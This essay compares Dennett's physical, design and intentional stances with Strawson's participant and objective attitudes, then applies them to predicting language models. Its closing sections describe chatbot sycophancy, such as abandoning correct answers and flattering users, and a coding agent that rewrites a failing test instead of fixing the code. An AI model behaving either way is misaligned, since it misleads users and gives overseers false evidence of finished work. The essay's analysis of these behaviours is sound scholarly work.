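# Predicting AI systems as agents and holding them to account: Dennett's stances and Strawson's stances compared

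## What are the two sets of stances, and what is each for?

A stance, in the philosophical sense, is the set of assumptions and expectations a person brings to a thing, or to another person, before dealing with it. Two philosophers gave the idea its best-known forms. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher of mind, mostly wanted to know how people predict complicated things. He described three stances for predicting what a system will do, based on its physics, its design, or the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational. Peter Strawson (1919–2006), an English philosopher at Oxford, mostly wanted to know what people are doing when they hold each other responsible. He described two stances, which he called "attitudes", that people take toward one another. In the participant stance, they are involved with the other person and so open to resentment and gratitude. In the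 objective stance, they stand back and see the other as someone to understand, manage, treat or avoid.

Both men wrote decades before language models made it possible to converse with a computer about almost anything. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a language model into an assistant. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting how documents continue, including books, news articles, computer code and arguments on web forums. In post-training, the developer adjusts the parameters again, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and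 harmful ones less likely. Nobody writes the replies by hand, which is why a shorter post on Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes such assistants as "grown" rather than programmed. Many models also produce intermediate steps before a final answer, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes large gains in mathematics and software engineering to this technique. To turn an assistant into an agent, a developer connects it to tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or code to run, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is over, often with little human supervision.

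### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) introduced his stances in *Intentional Systems* through a single example, in which he imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move.

In principle, the player could predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, using the laws of nature and the actual state of this particular machine. The player would follow the electrical energy of the typed input through every circuit until the machine printed its reply. Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor", because the number of variables would overwhelm any human calculator. The physical stance is mostly for predicting malfunctions, which no other stance allows except in devices that engineers build to fail on schedule. For example, a computer full of flood water will not answer, and nobody could predict that from knowing its program or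 chess.

A player who has a copy of the program can predict the computer's moves without working through the physics. The design stance requires knowing what the parts of a system are for and assuming that each part does its job. The predictor chooses how finely to divide the system. The same computer might be treated as modules that generate strategies and test their consequences, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. People use the design stance all day without noticing, as when they expect a struck match to light or a pruned shrub to grow back thicker. They don't need to look inside the match or the shrub, but their prediction can fail if something has gone wrong, for example if the match is damp.

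By 1971, Dennett reported, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was the intentional stance, which means treating the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent. The player asks which move would be most rational given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and its information. That information may well include facts about the player. If the computer has a record of the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, the player should expect it to offer some exchanges. Dennett thought it only a small step from here to calling the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires", and he used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can predict by taking that step.

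The intentional stance requires a stronger assumption than the design stance does. The player must suppose that the machine works as its designers intended and also that they designed it well enough to make the sensible move. Dennett calls such predictions "precarious". The player may misjudge the machine's goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or the player may be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which has been normal since chess programs overtook the strongest humans in the late 1990s. An amateur facing a modern program can predict that it will reply strongly and eventually win, without being able to name its next move.

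People do not usually give up the intentional stance because of mistakes of this sort. Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, observed that a sensible player first assumes a new opponent is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as particular weaknesses appear. People treat each other the same way. If a colleague walks straight past a warning sign, others first guess that she did not see it or cannot read the language, and they doubt her reason only much later. People abandon the intentional stance toward a human being only in extreme cases, and then, if they have learned enough about the person's patterns of response, they may fall back on something like the design stance. Dennett's example was an asylum attendant steering a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

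A person moves up from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, when the calculation becomes unmanageable, and moves back down when an assumption fails. The choice also depends on what the person is trying to do. Dennett assigned the intentional stance to someone playing against the computer, the design stance to someone redesigning it and the physical stance to someone repairing it. One person could fill all three roles without contradiction.

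The method also works on living things. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go to the cheese. This takes no theory of mouse neurology or knowledge of the animal's training, only the assumption that the mouse has noticed both, wants the cheese and would rather avoid the cat. Dennett argued that a traveller could begin to predict the inhabitants of a distant planet in the same way, even if they looked like nothing on Earth, provided that natural selection had fitted their behaviour to their needs.

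Unlike an ordinary causal explanation, an explanation from the intentional stance has to show why an action made sense. Dennett contrasted two sentences about a man and a gun. In the first, the man's belief that the gun was loaded caused his heart attack. In the second, he threw himself to the floor because he believed that the gun was loaded. Both mention a belief, but only the second makes what happened reasonable in light of it. To confirm the first, a doctor would have to rule out other causes of the heart attack, as with any physical event.

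Dennett argued in these early papers that a chess player need not care whether the computer really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether we call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". The success of the intentional stance is "a matter settled pragmatically", and the decision to adopt it is "not intrinsically right or wrong". A player who refuses to treat the machine as rational will lose many games. Someone who tries to forecast the weather by treating the West Wind as a rational agent will fail, and that failure is the only reason not to treat the wind as an intentional system. A computer can qualify as an intentional system whatever its material or origin, whether or not it is conscious, and whether or not it has any place "in the community of moral agents". Dennett also described the chess machine's rationality as "pinched and artificial", since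 it can only play chess.

By 1973 Dennett was also using the stances to argue against many philosophers' fear that a complete physical explanation of a human movement would rule out any explanation by reasons, and responsibility with it. For example, if an apparently well-aimed kick in the pants turns out to come from an epileptic discharge in the brain, observers stop looking for a motive and stop blaming the kicker. If neuroscience could eventually explain every kick physically, it might seem that nobody would ever be to blame for one. Dennett held that this inference relies on the wrong features of the example. In arguing against it, he drew on Strawson and added a fourth, "personal" stance that brings in moral commitment.

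### What Strawson wanted to save

Strawson (1962) had addressed an older version of the same fear in his British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, where he asked what would become of blame if determinism were true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one way for things to unfold (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility*). The people Strawson called pessimists held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame and punishment has no justification. The optimists replied that blame and punishment are justified because they regulate behaviour in socially useful ways.

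Strawson agreed with the optimists' conclusion but not with their reason for it. He thought usefulness was the wrong sort of basis for blame as people understand it. The pessimists had noticed that something was missing from the optimists' account, but they tried to fill the gap with a kind of freedom that requires determinism to be false. Strawson proposed to fill it with familiar facts about how people feel when others treat them well or badly.

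In Strawson's central example, someone who steps on my hand in contempt provokes a resentment I would not feel if they did it by accident while trying to help me, though the pain may be the same. Similarly, I feel a gratitude toward someone who means to do me good that I would not feel toward someone whose plans happened to help me. Strawson calls such responses reactive attitudes, and they also include forgiveness and hurt feelings. They respond to the quality of another person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an action shows. We feel some of them on our own behalf, but we can also feel indignation on behalf of a third party, and guilt is the corresponding response to our own conduct. All of these attitudes reflect a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of good will. Strawson does not treat this demand as something separate from the attitudes: "The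 making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes."

A person who has done harm can answer the demand with an excuse or an exemption. Suppose a bus driver brakes and a passenger steps hard on a stranger's foot. "Sorry, I lost my balance" is an excuse. It makes resentment of this one act inappropriate by showing that the act contained no ill will, but the passenger remains as accountable as anybody else for whatever he does next. If a two-year-old stamps on the foot on purpose, "She's only two" is an exemption. The speaker doesn't deny that she meant it, but gives a reason not to hold her accountable at all, or not yet. The philosopher Gary Watson introduced the two labels in 1987, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the distinction is Strawson's. Strawson's exempting pleas included severe mental illness, the lack of any moral sense, and temporary conditions, such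 as great strain or hypnosis, about which people say that someone "wasn't himself".

Accepting an excuse is part of normal life between people, but accepting an exemption means taking the objective stance, which changes your whole way of relating to the person, at least for a time. Strawson allowed that this stance can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the love that two adults feel for each other. He wrote that if you see someone wholly in this way, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". You can only quarrel with someone whose regard you could demand and who might come to see the point of your complaint.

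People can also take the objective stance toward ordinary adults. A negotiator may take it as an aid to policy, an exhausted spouse as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", and a novelist, perhaps, out of curiosity. The two stances are in tension but don't strictly exclude each other. Parents of small children combine them in a mixture that shifts as the child grows, and psychoanalysts suspend their ordinary reactions to a patient with the aim of no longer needing to.

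Strawson's influential description of the participant stance, as "involvement or participation in a human relationship", is thin. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, points out that such involvement is not enough for the stance. Parents are surely involved in a human relationship with a newborn, yet they do not resent it for crying. They care for it and shape it, which is closer to the objective stance. Beglin's own examples better convey what Strawson meant. Someone who sees a stranger drop litter is apt to feel indignant and shoot the stranger a look, rather than just record the event and consider how to reduce littering. Someone who receives kind words does not just take mild pleasure in them, as she might in a good weather report. The participant stance involves wanting some sort of exchange with the other person, though what sort is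 disputed.

### Would determinism put an end to resentment?

Strawson used these distinctions to restate the pessimists' worry as a question about the pleas, namely whether determinism would excuse or exempt everyone. It would not excuse everyone, because determinism does not imply that people who cause harm are always ignorant of it or always have overriding reasons. If nobody ever did harm from ill will, he remarked, that would show "the reign of universal goodwill". Determinism would not exempt everyone either, because exemptions go to people who are abnormal or immature, and not everyone can be abnormal.

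Strawson also considered whether belief in determinism might lead people to take the objective stance toward everybody, all the time. He granted that this is conceivable in the abstract but thought it "practically inconceivable" for human beings as they are, because ordinary relationships consist so largely of being open to these feelings. He added that people take the objective stance toward someone for other reasons, such as that the person is deluded or that they themselves need a rest, and never because of a belief about determinism. He also answered the objection that what matters is what it would be rational to do. If people had such a choice, he replied, they could make it rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life, and whether determinism is true would have no bearing on that.

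Part of this argument failed. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) recounts a 1995 exchange in which the philosopher Rajendra Prasad challenged it. Strawson had argued that excuses and exemptions make resentment inappropriate, that determinism implies neither, and that determinism therefore does not make resentment inappropriate. Prasad objected that the conclusion does not follow, because determinism might itself be a further reason why resentment is inappropriate. To block this objection, Strawson would need the premise that only the familiar excuses and exemptions can make resentment inappropriate, which assumes what he set out to prove. Strawson conceded that the argument was "either invalid or question-begging".

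He offered a direct defence in its place. An agent could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters for blame, if he was not compelled, had the means and opportunity to do something else, knew what he was doing, and chose it in the light of his own beliefs and preferences. A person can meet all these conditions even if every event has a cause. Strawson was content to have "dwindled into a mere compatibilist", someone who holds that freedom and responsibility are compatible with determinism. His account of excuses and exemptions still stands, despite the concession, as a description of how people actually respond to one another. But his list of them may be incomplete, so anyone who proposes a new ground for withholding blame deserves an argument about that particular ground.

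### Two tests

The frameworks differ first in what makes a stance correct. A chess player is right to adopt the intentional stance if it correctly predicts her opponent's moves. Resentment is not a prediction, so it can't be tested this way. Suppose a man forgets the date of his sister's operation and she resents it. Whether her resentment is appropriate depends on whether he forgot out of indifference or because the hospital moved the date and told nobody. It also depends on what a brother owes a sister, since the same lapse in a distant acquaintance would hardly count as a slight. If she had predicted that he would forget, being right would not cancel her resentment and could easily make it worse.

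Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so fear of a venomous snake is fitting even if it paralyses someone at the wrong moment. Resentment, on most accounts, presents its object as having shown too little good will, though philosophers disagree about what else it involves and therefore about whom one can fittingly resent. Whether either emotion is fitting doesn't depend on whether it is useful, so an employee may be wise to suppress resentment that her manager deserves.

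The two tests are not completely separate, because Strawson let people take up the objective stance for practical reasons, and then it matters whether the stance works. But he set limits on this that Dennett did not set for the chess computer. Dennett's player can change stance between one move and the next without harm to herself and without what Dennett called "inhumanities" toward the machine. Strawson thought that people could not keep up the objective stance toward normal adults for long, and that holding it toward everyone would leave a person isolated, however well it helped him predict what they would do.

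## How do the two sets of stances map onto each other?

Dennett made this comparison himself in *Mechanism and Responsibility*. Soon after setting out the physical, design and intentional stances, he remarked that Strawson and Donald MacKay, a neuroscientist at Keele University in England, had drawn much the same distinction. In 1962 MacKay had contrasted the "personal aspect" of some systems with their "mechanical aspect". Dennett liked MacKay's point that people decide which aspect to attend to rather than discover which is correct. But he complained that both men had given the distinction a "premature moral dimension", because they seemed to think that taking the personal or participant attitude toward a system admits it to the moral community.

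### Dennett's fourth stance

MacKay imagined someone dealing with a living human body, Joe, as one person deals with another. At that level, he wrote, Joe has claims on us and we have claims on Joe, so we may not tamper with his brain or take his body apart. Joe has these claims because of the kind of interaction he can sustain with us, whatever his brain is made of.

Dennett replied that MacKay had treated two choices as one. The first is to move from the mechanistic stances (the physical and the design stance) to the intentional stance, which has no moral weight. Dennett saw nothing monstrous in dismantling a computer one plays chess with, or even a robot "with whom one has long conversations". The second choice is to treat the system as a person with moral standing. People may find this "psychologically irresistible" once they have made the first choice, but Dennett held that it is "logically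 distinct". A hunter, for example, can use the intentional stance to outthink a tiger without treating the tiger as a person.

Dennett called the result of the second choice the personal stance. It presupposes the intentional stance, because someone who takes it treats the system as having beliefs and desires and adds a moral commitment to it. The intentional stance presupposes neither of the mechanistic stances, since a chess player can ask which move would be sensible while knowing nothing about programs or circuits. Dennett did not think that every kind of caring amounts to moral commitment. A gardener may fuss over his flowers and a miser over his coins, but neither treats them as having a point of view.

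Three years later, in *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett made the personal stance one of six conditions for being a person. On this view, something is a person partly because others treat it as one. He warned that treating something as a person is not the same as being kind to it. He cited Thomas Nagel's remark that a person can be extremely hostile to someone while still treating him as a person, and Dwight Van de Vate's observation that a murderer, unlike some people who commit manslaughter, treats the victim as a person.

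The personal stance is close to Strawson's participant stance, but its "moral commitment" covers both protection and accountability, which do not always go together. MacKay invokes protection when he forbids us to tamper with Joe's brain, while accountability leaves Joe open to our resentment if he treats us badly. A man with advanced dementia keeps his full claim to protection, though his family may rightly stop holding him to account for what he says to them. Strawson's participant stance is about accountability, so it is the more exact term for questions about blame.

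Dennett's charge of premature moralising fits MacKay better than it fits Strawson. MacKay moved quickly from a kind of interaction to a set of moral claims, at least in the passage Dennett quoted. He was more careful later, in *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (MacKay 1985), where he described recognising another person as "a matter of commitment". He wrote that a human appearance demands this commitment and that events normally justify it, although a visitor to a waxworks may mistakenly consult a wax policeman. He compared a rule-following computer program to a secret agent who plays an invented character. People can talk to the character and form a view of his personality, but there is still only one man in the room. Similarly, MacKay argued, a satisfying exchange of messages with such a program does not prove that anyone is there. He left open whether some other artificial system could embody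 a conscious person.

Strawson identified the participant stance by the resentment and gratitude that go with it, so he was describing Dennett's second choice, whether to hold something to account. He could have confused this with the first choice, whether to predict it as an agent, only if he had used "participant attitude" to mean the intentional stance.

### Negotiating with someone you cannot reason with

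Dennett glossed Strawson's objective attitude as "my design or physical stances". If he is right, the two frameworks correspond closely. A person who detaches from someone stops treating him as a rational agent and starts treating him as a mechanism, and a person who engages with him does the reverse.

The equation is hard to square with Strawson's sentence about fighting and quarrelling, which Dennett had quoted a page earlier. In the rest of that sentence, Strawson allows that you may talk to someone whom you see wholly objectively, and "even negotiate with him", but says you can at most pretend to reason with him. A police negotiator who offers a kidnapper a car in exchange for two hostages has to work out what he wants, what he believes about his situation and which offers he would think worth taking. She also has to consider what he believes about her intentions, since he will refuse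 the car if he suspects a trap. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett calls anything to which we ascribe beliefs about beliefs a second-order intentional system, and he applies the term strictly enough to explain away the case of a dog that apparently tricked its owner out of a chair. So the negotiator is using a more elaborate form of the intentional stance than most chess players need, and she can do it without feeling any resentment.

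*Accountability (II)* (Bennett, 2008) provides another case, though Bennett does not use it against Dennett. He discusses the philosopher Moritz Schlick, who, like Strawson's optimists, explained blame by its effects. On Schlick's theory, blame and punishment apply moral pressure by leaving a person with a thought such as "if I do this, I will probably suffer for it", which may change what he decides. Nobody blames a baby, on this theory, because a baby cannot be swayed in this way. Bennett notes that someone could apply moral pressure cheerfully, feigning anger where it helps, and he treats this way of dealing with people as requiring the objective attitude. Yet a threat works only on someone who understands it and prefers to avoid the penalty, so anyone who manages people by threats has to think about their beliefs and desires.

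The intentional stance also works well with some of the people Strawson exempts, though it may fail with others. He exempts people whose picture of reality is "pure fantasy", people who act out unconscious purposes, and people he calls moral idiots. If a man is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning the water, his family can predict that he will buy it in bottles. A swindler with no moral sense may plan more rationally than his victims do. Dennett came close to conceding the point in 1976, when he wrote that we stop treating a man as accountable once we declare him insane, but that our dealings with him remain "virtually indistinguishable from normal personal interactions" unless he is very far gone. Dennett's 1973 example of an asylum attendant who steers a patient by his compulsions therefore looks like an extreme case.

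There is still something to say for the equation. Dennett held that "reason, not regard" separates the intentional stance from the mechanistic ones. If you cannot reason with a person you see objectively, you may seem to have dropped the assumption of rationality on which the intentional stance depends. Strawson also describes a detached person as concentrating on "how he works", which sounds very like the design stance. Bennett takes the core of the objective attitude to be an inquiry into how something is structured or how it functions. Even the police negotiator might be working from the design stance, if she is following a script that has calmed people down in past sieges without knowing why it works.

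Reasoning with someone is different from reasoning about him. A chess player can work out how her opponent will reason without exchanging a single argument with him. Strawson holds that we cannot reason with someone while our attitude towards him is wholly objective, and this applies whatever the other person's abilities are. Suppose a manager handles a difficult but sane colleague by timing her request for the day after his promotion. She is relying on his good sense, but she cannot reason with him while her attitude stays wholly objective, because she is no longer treating his opinion as an answer to hers.

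Beglin argues that to take the participant stance is to treat someone as a "normative interlocutor", a person with whom we settle what should matter between us. He starts from the philosopher Lawrence Stern's suggestion that reasoning and quarrelling both give the other person a chance to change us, but he thinks this asks for too much openness. He recalls quarrelling with his sister over whose turn it was to wash the dishes, without supposing for a moment that she might be right. In his main example, Matt wants his fiancée Fabiana to take his surname, partly to please his traditionalist parents, and she thinks the custom sexist. If Matt has a headache and tells her to keep her name because he can't think about it any more, she gets the outcome she wanted, but he still has not recognised why it matters to her. A button that changed his mind for him would not help either. Beglin adds that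 people who care more about securing an outcome than about sharing an understanding are inclined to "negotiate and barter" instead of reasoning.

In either frame of mind, Fabiana could predict Matt equally well from his beliefs and desires. If she cared only about the outcome, she might even study them more carefully. So Dennett's equation is wrong as a general rule. A person taking the objective stance may use the physical, the design or the intentional stance to make predictions, whichever works.

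### The four combinations

A person might therefore take both the intentional and participant stances, only one, or neither. The table gives examples, with a question mark next to the doubtful one.

| | With the participant stance | Without the participant stance |
|---|---|---|
| With the intentional stance | Fabiana quarrels with Matt about her surname | A negotiator bargains with a kidnapper; a player looks for a chess computer's best move |
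| Without the intentional stance | A motorist dotes on her car (?) | A surgeon treats a patient's epileptic seizures; a mechanic repairs an engine |

Most ordinary social life is like the case of Fabiana and Matt. People also commonly take the intentional stance without the participant stance. Dennett reports that loggers in the Maine woods call a tree "he" and say that a young spruce "wants to spread his limbs". They also know that a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into blossoming. He regards this as an efficient way to predict trees without knowing their biology. The loggers presumably don't resent the trees, as someone taking the participant stance might.

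A person can even care about another's good or ill will without taking the participant stance. Beglin describes parents who learn that their young child has hurt another child at daycare. They may understand that she meant to do it, and they care a great deal about how she regards other people. They respond by worrying about her and about whether they are bringing her up well, and may feel no resentment or indignation.

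The surgeon and the mechanic take neither stance, but only the surgeon is temporarily setting aside a way she might otherwise relate to her patient. Strawson defined the objective attitude as an attitude to another human being, and it would be odd to call the mechanic detached from the engine. "Without the participant stance" is therefore a wider category than "in the objective stance".

The motorist comes from Dennett, who observed that a person can tend her car "in a bath of sentiment". His example shows that warmth does not depend on the intentional stance. But fondness for a car, like the miser's love of his coins, is not a case of the participant stance. To fill that corner of the table, she would have to resent the car for failing to start. Suppose she kicks it and calls it a traitor. If she is imagining for a moment that it meant to let her down, she is ascribing a motive to it. If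 she is not, she is just frustrated, because someone who sees no attitudes in a thing has nothing to resent. Beglin makes a similar point by imagining a disease that kills everyone who treats him as an equal and leaves him among people who despise him. The disease threatens his standing as surely as a bigot could, but he could not intelligibly resent it.

That seems to leave the corner empty, but whether it is depends on how strictly we take the word "predict". In Dennett's account, predictions from the intentional stance do not rest on "a wealth of experience" of the system's past behavior. Yet people often resent people they predict from experience. A woman whose friend is always an hour late may invite him for seven when she plans to eat at eight, much as she might allow for a slow train, and still resent him every time. Bennett mentions gratitude to a dead benefactor, whose behavior can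 no longer be predicted. In both cases the person ascribes attitudes, such as carelessness about her time or a wish to help her, without using them to forecast anything.

People often hold someone to account without taking the intentional stance, if taking that stance means using beliefs, desires and other attitudes to predict what he will do. No one does so if it means only ascribing those attitudes to him. Dennett was right that holding someone to account depends on seeing him as an agent, but this requires interpreting what he did, which a person can do without being able to predict what he will do next.

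### Intelligence and humanity

Dennett also objected to Strawson's remark about the tension between the two attitudes. "One is tempted to say: between our humanity and our intelligence," Strawson wrote, but he added that to say so "would be to distort both notions". Dennett quoted all of this and said that Strawson was proposing a mistaken contrast, "albeit cautiously". He thought the mistake was to pair the mechanistic stances with cold intelligence and the intentional stance with emotion. A chess player can take the intentional stance toward an opponent without emotion, and a motorist can have strong feelings toward a machine.

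This is an unfair account of what Strawson believed. He mentioned the pairing as a temptation and rejected it in the next sentence. He also allowed that the objective attitude can include a good deal of emotion, and Dennett had quoted part of that passage too. The example of the cold chess player counts against Strawson only if the intentional stance and the participant stance are the same. If they are different, Strawson can agree that the player is both clever and detached.

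Dennett could have made more of a footnote in which Strawson asks whether people would be nearer to being "purely rational creatures" the more the objective attitude dominated their relations with others. Strawson answers that "this might be said", but adds that if people had a choice, it would not necessarily be rational to become more purely rational than they are. So he kept some link between detachment and one kind of rationality, while denying that detachment is always wiser. Strawson also never explained how contrasting humanity with intelligence distorts both notions. Dennett's examples help explain how it distorts the notion of intelligence. It takes intelligence to work out what another person believes and wants, and Fabiana needs as much of it to argue with Matt as the negotiator needs to bargain with the kidnapper.

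### Can a person be engaged and detached at once?

Strawson allowed that the two attitudes can coexist, but he called them "profoundly, opposed" and did not say why. Bennett thinks the conflict is psychological. Many people find they cannot stay angry with someone while thinking hard about what makes him behave as he does. Bennett quotes the narrator of Dostoyevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who thinks about an insult until it seems "something like toothache, for which nobody is to blame".

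Bennett tentatively suggests that the two attitudes conflict because reactive attitudes prepare us to interact with someone, while the objective attitude prepares us to investigate them. He compares trying to do both to preparing for a sexual encounter and an after-dinner speech at the same time. The interaction need not happen, since people resent thieves they cannot identify and oppressors they hope never to see again. Close relationships also don't always involve reactive feelings. A therapist can work closely with a client for years without resenting anything the client does. Bennett admits that the conflict needs to be made clearer, and that some people say they can hold both attitudes at once.

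If Bennett is right, resentment conflicts with a certain kind of inquiry, not with prediction as such. A man arguing with his wife may know which old grievance she will raise next, because he knows what she thinks and wants, and still be just as angry. If he begins to wonder whether her temper comes from an overactive thyroid, the quarrel may well end. People can easily take the intentional stance toward someone they resent, while taking the design or physical stance often ends the resentment, at least for a while. That may be why Dennett's equation looked plausible. People who detach often turn to mechanistic explanations, though the negotiator detaches without doing so.

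*The objective stance and the boundary problem* (Bagnoli 2021) makes detachment look less like inquiry. It describes both of Strawson's stances as ways of relating to others as agents, and says people continually switch between them for practical reasons. Some of these reasons concern the other person. For example, it would be unfair to blame someone for behaviour that he could not guide by reason. Others concern the person who detaches. Someone who has suffered abuse may protect herself by coming to see the abuser as a man in the grip of envy and rage rather than as someone acting for reasons, which is very close to what Dennett had in mind.

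Bagnoli also describes retaliatory retreat, in which a person who feels hurt withdraws from ordinary dealings with someone to punish him. Here a reactive attitude, the desire for revenge, leads to the objective stance. The punishment works only if the other person notices the withdrawal and minds it, so whoever inflicts it is counting on his beliefs and feelings. Beglin notes that the objective and participant stances can also coexist in relations with children, even very young ones. Bagnoli argues that children learn right from wrong partly by meeting other people's reactions, so adults who suspended all such reactions would hinder that learning.

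Bennett and Bagnoli disagree about whether detachment can wrong someone. For Bennett, reactive feelings are sometimes permissible and never required, so it is never simply wrong to give one up by viewing the other person as "a case". For Bagnoli, the objective stance is a one-sided act that denies the other person equal standing and a chance to answer, and taking it without good reason wrongs him. A player does not wrong Dennett's chess computer, or lower its standing, by predicting its moves from its program instead of its strategy.

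Both may be right about people, because feeling resentment is different from giving someone a hearing. A woman whose husband treats each of her complaints as a symptom of stress may not want to make him angry, but she can still fairly object that he has stopped listening to her reasons.

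## Is the intentional stance the best way to predict a language model?

Chatbots tend to agree with their users. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a chatbot may correctly answer Canberra, then apologize and change its answer when he objects that it is surely Sydney. If a user submits a dull poem as her own, the chatbot may call it moving. AI researchers call this sycophancy, and it is a good test of Dennett's stances because people would like to know when a model will flatter them and what it will say.

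Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rules out the physical stance because nobody could do the calculation, the same reason Dennett gave for his chess computer. A developer can instead run a copy of the model on the same input and see what it outputs. But this gives her only one reply at a time, and a second run may differ because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. To predict how the model will respond to inputs that nobody has tried, she needs a generalisation, which both the design stance and the intentional stance offer.

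### A wish to please, or a history of approval

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the model as wanting to please its user and having beliefs about what would please him. She can then make quite specific predictions. If a user asks for an opinion on his brother's business plan and says it looks hopeless, the model will probably find fault with it, but if he presents the same plan as his own, the model will probably find promise in it. The predictor only has to work out what the user hopes to hear, and doesn't need to have seen a similar conversation before.

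From the design stance, the habit comes from training. In a common form of post-training, human raters compare several replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kind they prefer. Raters often like agreement and may not notice that a flattering answer is wrong, so the adjustments make agreement more likely. Someone who knows this can make predictions that don't follow from assuming the model wants to please. She will expect the same habit in other companies' chatbots if they were trained in the same way. She will expect it to be worst on questions where the raters could not check the answers, and to weaken if the developer starts rewarding replies that correct the user. She may also expect flattery when the model isn't talking to a person, for example when another program is sending the messages.

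The training account is much less useful for predicting particular replies. To get such a prediction from "It will tend to agree", someone has to read the message and work out what agreeing with it would involve, which means treating the message as expressing an opinion and the reply as a response to it.

In some cases the two accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose a user tells a model that she would be happiest if it found the mistake in her proof. A rational system that wanted to please her would look hard for the mistake, while a system with a trained habit of approval might praise the proof anyway. If the model praises the proof, the predictor can keep the intentional stance by supposing that the model wants to please but is bad at it, much as Dennett's chess player lowers her estimate of a weak opponent's skill. But a predictor who has to make many such adjustments would do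 better to think about how the model was trained.

Developers do not usually intend to build a model that flatters users, so someone who applied the design stance strictly would treat sycophancy as a fault and wrongly predict accurate answers. Predictions based on training are better because they rely on what the developers actually rewarded rather than what they meant to reward. Biologists reason in a similar way when they treat an organism as designed by natural selection, which has no intentions. They can explain a craving for sugar by what helped our ancestors survive, even if the craving now does harm.

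The two stances therefore work best together. A model's training history suggests which desire to ascribe to it, in this case a desire to please the user instead of informing him, and we can then use the intentional stance to predict particular replies from that desire. Dennett's own method allows this. As Frankish summarises it, the predictor ascribes the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have, given its needs, senses and life history, and training is the closest thing a language model has to a life history.

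### What does a chatbot want?

Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking about Honoré de Balzac's wedding. The chatbot said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and then answered correctly that he was not in Rome that day and that his bride was also in Berdychiv. When told that Sally wanted to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married, it said she should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the chatbot the belief that Balzac married there. He says the design stance predicts only that it will reply appropriately. Similarly, if a model were trained on a language you can't read, you could be sure it would give a suitable answer but have no idea what the answer would be.

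The predictions are not perfect. In another trial the chatbot put the wedding in Paris, and the intentional stance predicts only the gist of a reply, never its exact words. But Frankish notes that it predicts people in about the same detail. By 1987 Dennett held that being a believer in the fullest sense requires nothing more than behaviour that is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Frankish concludes that, by this standard, language models have millions of beliefs.

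Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires. People inform, warn and advise each other because they are social animals who need cooperation to survive. A language model has no needs, Frankish argues, so there is no reason to ascribe to it a desire to inform or help anyone. The one desire he ascribes to it is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, a chatbot that seems to warn you about a drug is only making a move in the game, as a chess computer does when it takes a bishop.

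Sycophancy is awkward for this proposal. A system that only wanted to play the chat game well would be truthful, so it would keep answering "Canberra". Frankish allows that models often break the rule about truth, but sycophantic errors lean systematically toward what the user believes. He also describes training on human feedback as improving a model's performance in the game. If so, the rules are whatever the raters preferred, which makes it hard to distinguish a desire to play the game from a desire to please.

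Frankish also considers whether people might only be playing the chat game. He answers that if we had only their words as evidence, we might well interpret them that way. We ascribe more desires to people because their words belong to a vast web of other behaviour. He was writing about chatbots that only exchanged text, but today's agents do more. A coding agent may write that it will check the tests, and then run them and edit the file that caused a failure. Its words fit with its other behaviour, and someone who ascribes to it the goal of getting the program to work can predict both. By Frankish's criterion, we therefore have some reason to ascribe a few more desires to such an agent.

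The predictor still has to choose the right goal. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. Someone who thinks the agent wants to repair the program will expect it to look for the fault. But if its training rewarded passing tests, it may rewrite the test so that the program can't fail. This resembles sycophancy, except that the agent satisfies a test instead of a user, and again knowing about the training would have suggested a better prediction. Ascribing goals is also less useful for prediction when behaviour is erratic. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that ascribing beliefs to a system is productive only if its behaviour is coherent enough to support inferences about what it will do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that accuracy can decline over a long conversation. A goal that helps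 us predict an agent's first steps may therefore be less useful for predicting its later ones.

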